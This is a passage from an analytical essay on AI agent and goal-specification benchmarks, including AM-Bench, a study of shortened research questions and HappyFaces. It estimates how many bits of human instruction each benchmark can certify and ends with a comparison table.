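*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. It has 48 tasks, each with complete instructions and six incomplete versions of them, and tests five models in four agent programs. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and obeys all its constraints, including any that the instructions left out.

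| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

For missing goals, the simple calculation gives log₂(76.5/12.5), or 2.6 bits. This is too high because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed even if it could have guessed the goal. The paper estimates that success would have risen by 24 points if every run with a question had gone as well as the runs with complete instructions, which implies that agents asked in roughly a third of runs. If they had guessed in those runs, and succeeded as often as in the others, about 18% of all runs would have succeeded and the figure would be 2.1 bits. Using the best of the 20 combinations of model and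 program instead of the average would lower it further.

For missing constraints, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, the benchmark could certify about 9.5 bits. But they cover only 48 tasks, and agents tend to fail the same task for the same reason. If we count each task once, the true success rate could be as high as 6%, and the benchmark could certify only 3.7 bits. The project's repository is public, so an agent's developers could have read the constraints, in which case the benchmark would certify even fewer bits for that agent.

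The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but they came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete versions. The first ranking was therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to handle vague requests.

Another October 2026 study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues), covers agents that search the web and write long reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues first looked at what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent, and found 176 cases where someone added information to a question after seeing the answer. The person added a limit, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

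The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the reports against what the complete question asked for. Removing limits or technical terms lowered the scores substantially for most agents. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so the reports were still accurate but answered a somewhat different question. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. They also used more search words that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read, which suggests that they filled the gaps from their priors.

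Removing preferences barely changed the agents' scores. Perhaps the agents guessed the preferences correctly, or perhaps the scoring hardly depends on them, as in the invoice benchmark, which checked only four of ten choices. To find out, Wen and colleagues could give an agent the opposite preference and see whether its score falls.

This test can certify very little information, because reports earn partial credit. If a report on the shortened question still earns half the marks, the test can't certify that the missing details carry more than 1 bit.

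### Smiling faces that say "SAD"

The last benchmark, Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, makes the alternative goals explicit with a set of pictures called HappyFaces. Like the sentences in AmbiBench, each picture has two features that could matter, a face that is either smiling or not and the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and the others always say "SAD", so the labels don't determine whether a program should classify the pictures by the face or the word.

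The program also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which mix the features, such as a smiling face that says "SAD". From these it has to produce two classifiers, one for each possible goal. A person could then show which one is intended by labelling a single mixed picture, which provides one bit of information. Asking for that label is more useful than asking for help with every confusing picture, because the answer determines how to classify all of them.

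The benchmark ends before that answer is given. It averages the scores of both classifiers, so it tests whether the program has found both goals. A program that reads only the word gets every picture right for one goal and half of them right for the other, an average of 75%, so only scores above that are much evidence that a program has found both. When 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mixed, Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5%.

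To test whether a program uses the human's answer, a designer could draw one of the two goals at random and score only the classifier the program picks. Without the answer, the program would pick correctly half the time and its average score would be 75%. A perfect score with the answer would therefore certify only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.4 bits. If the designer instead set a pass mark of 90%, the program would pass half the time without the answer, and the test could certify the full bit.

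A commenter on the benchmark asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier sees only the face and the other sees only the word. Someone replied that cropping would be cheating because it uses the developer's knowledge of what the features are. That's right for the current benchmark. In the version with a random goal, cropping wouldn't weaken the certificate, because a developer who knows both goals still doesn't know which one the person will choose.

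### The benchmarks side by side

The last column gives what each benchmark can certify about the human's message, using its published rules and scores.

| Benchmark | What the human supplies | Alternatives | Control runs | Bits certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASALT | Descriptions, demonstrations and feedback | Other things to do in Minecraft, though the four tasks are public | Random agent, imitation agent, human players | 0 |
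| AI Safety Gridworlds | Nothing about the hidden part of the goal | The visible reward with or without the hidden penalty | None that add human information | 0 |
| Building game | Building actions and corrections | Houses in a collection, out of 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements | Person alone, other assistants | Unknown without an assistant that can't see the person |
| QuestBench | Nothing after the problem itself | Possible values of the missing fact, if there is one | Complete problems | 0 |
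| LHAW, tasks from MCP-Atlas | Answers, or complete instructions | Anything the deleted text might have said | No questions, questions, complete instructions | About 0.7 from answers, 1.1 from complete instructions |
| *AM-Bench* | Complete instructions | Other goals, contexts or constraints that fit | Complete instructions and six incomplete versions | About 2.1 for goals, at most 3.7 for constraints |
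| Shortened research questions | The complete question | More specific questions that fit the short one | Complete and shortened questions | Low, because of partial credit |
| HappyFaces | Labelled pictures | Read the face or read the word | Both goals scored | 0, or up to 1 with a random goal and a pass mark |
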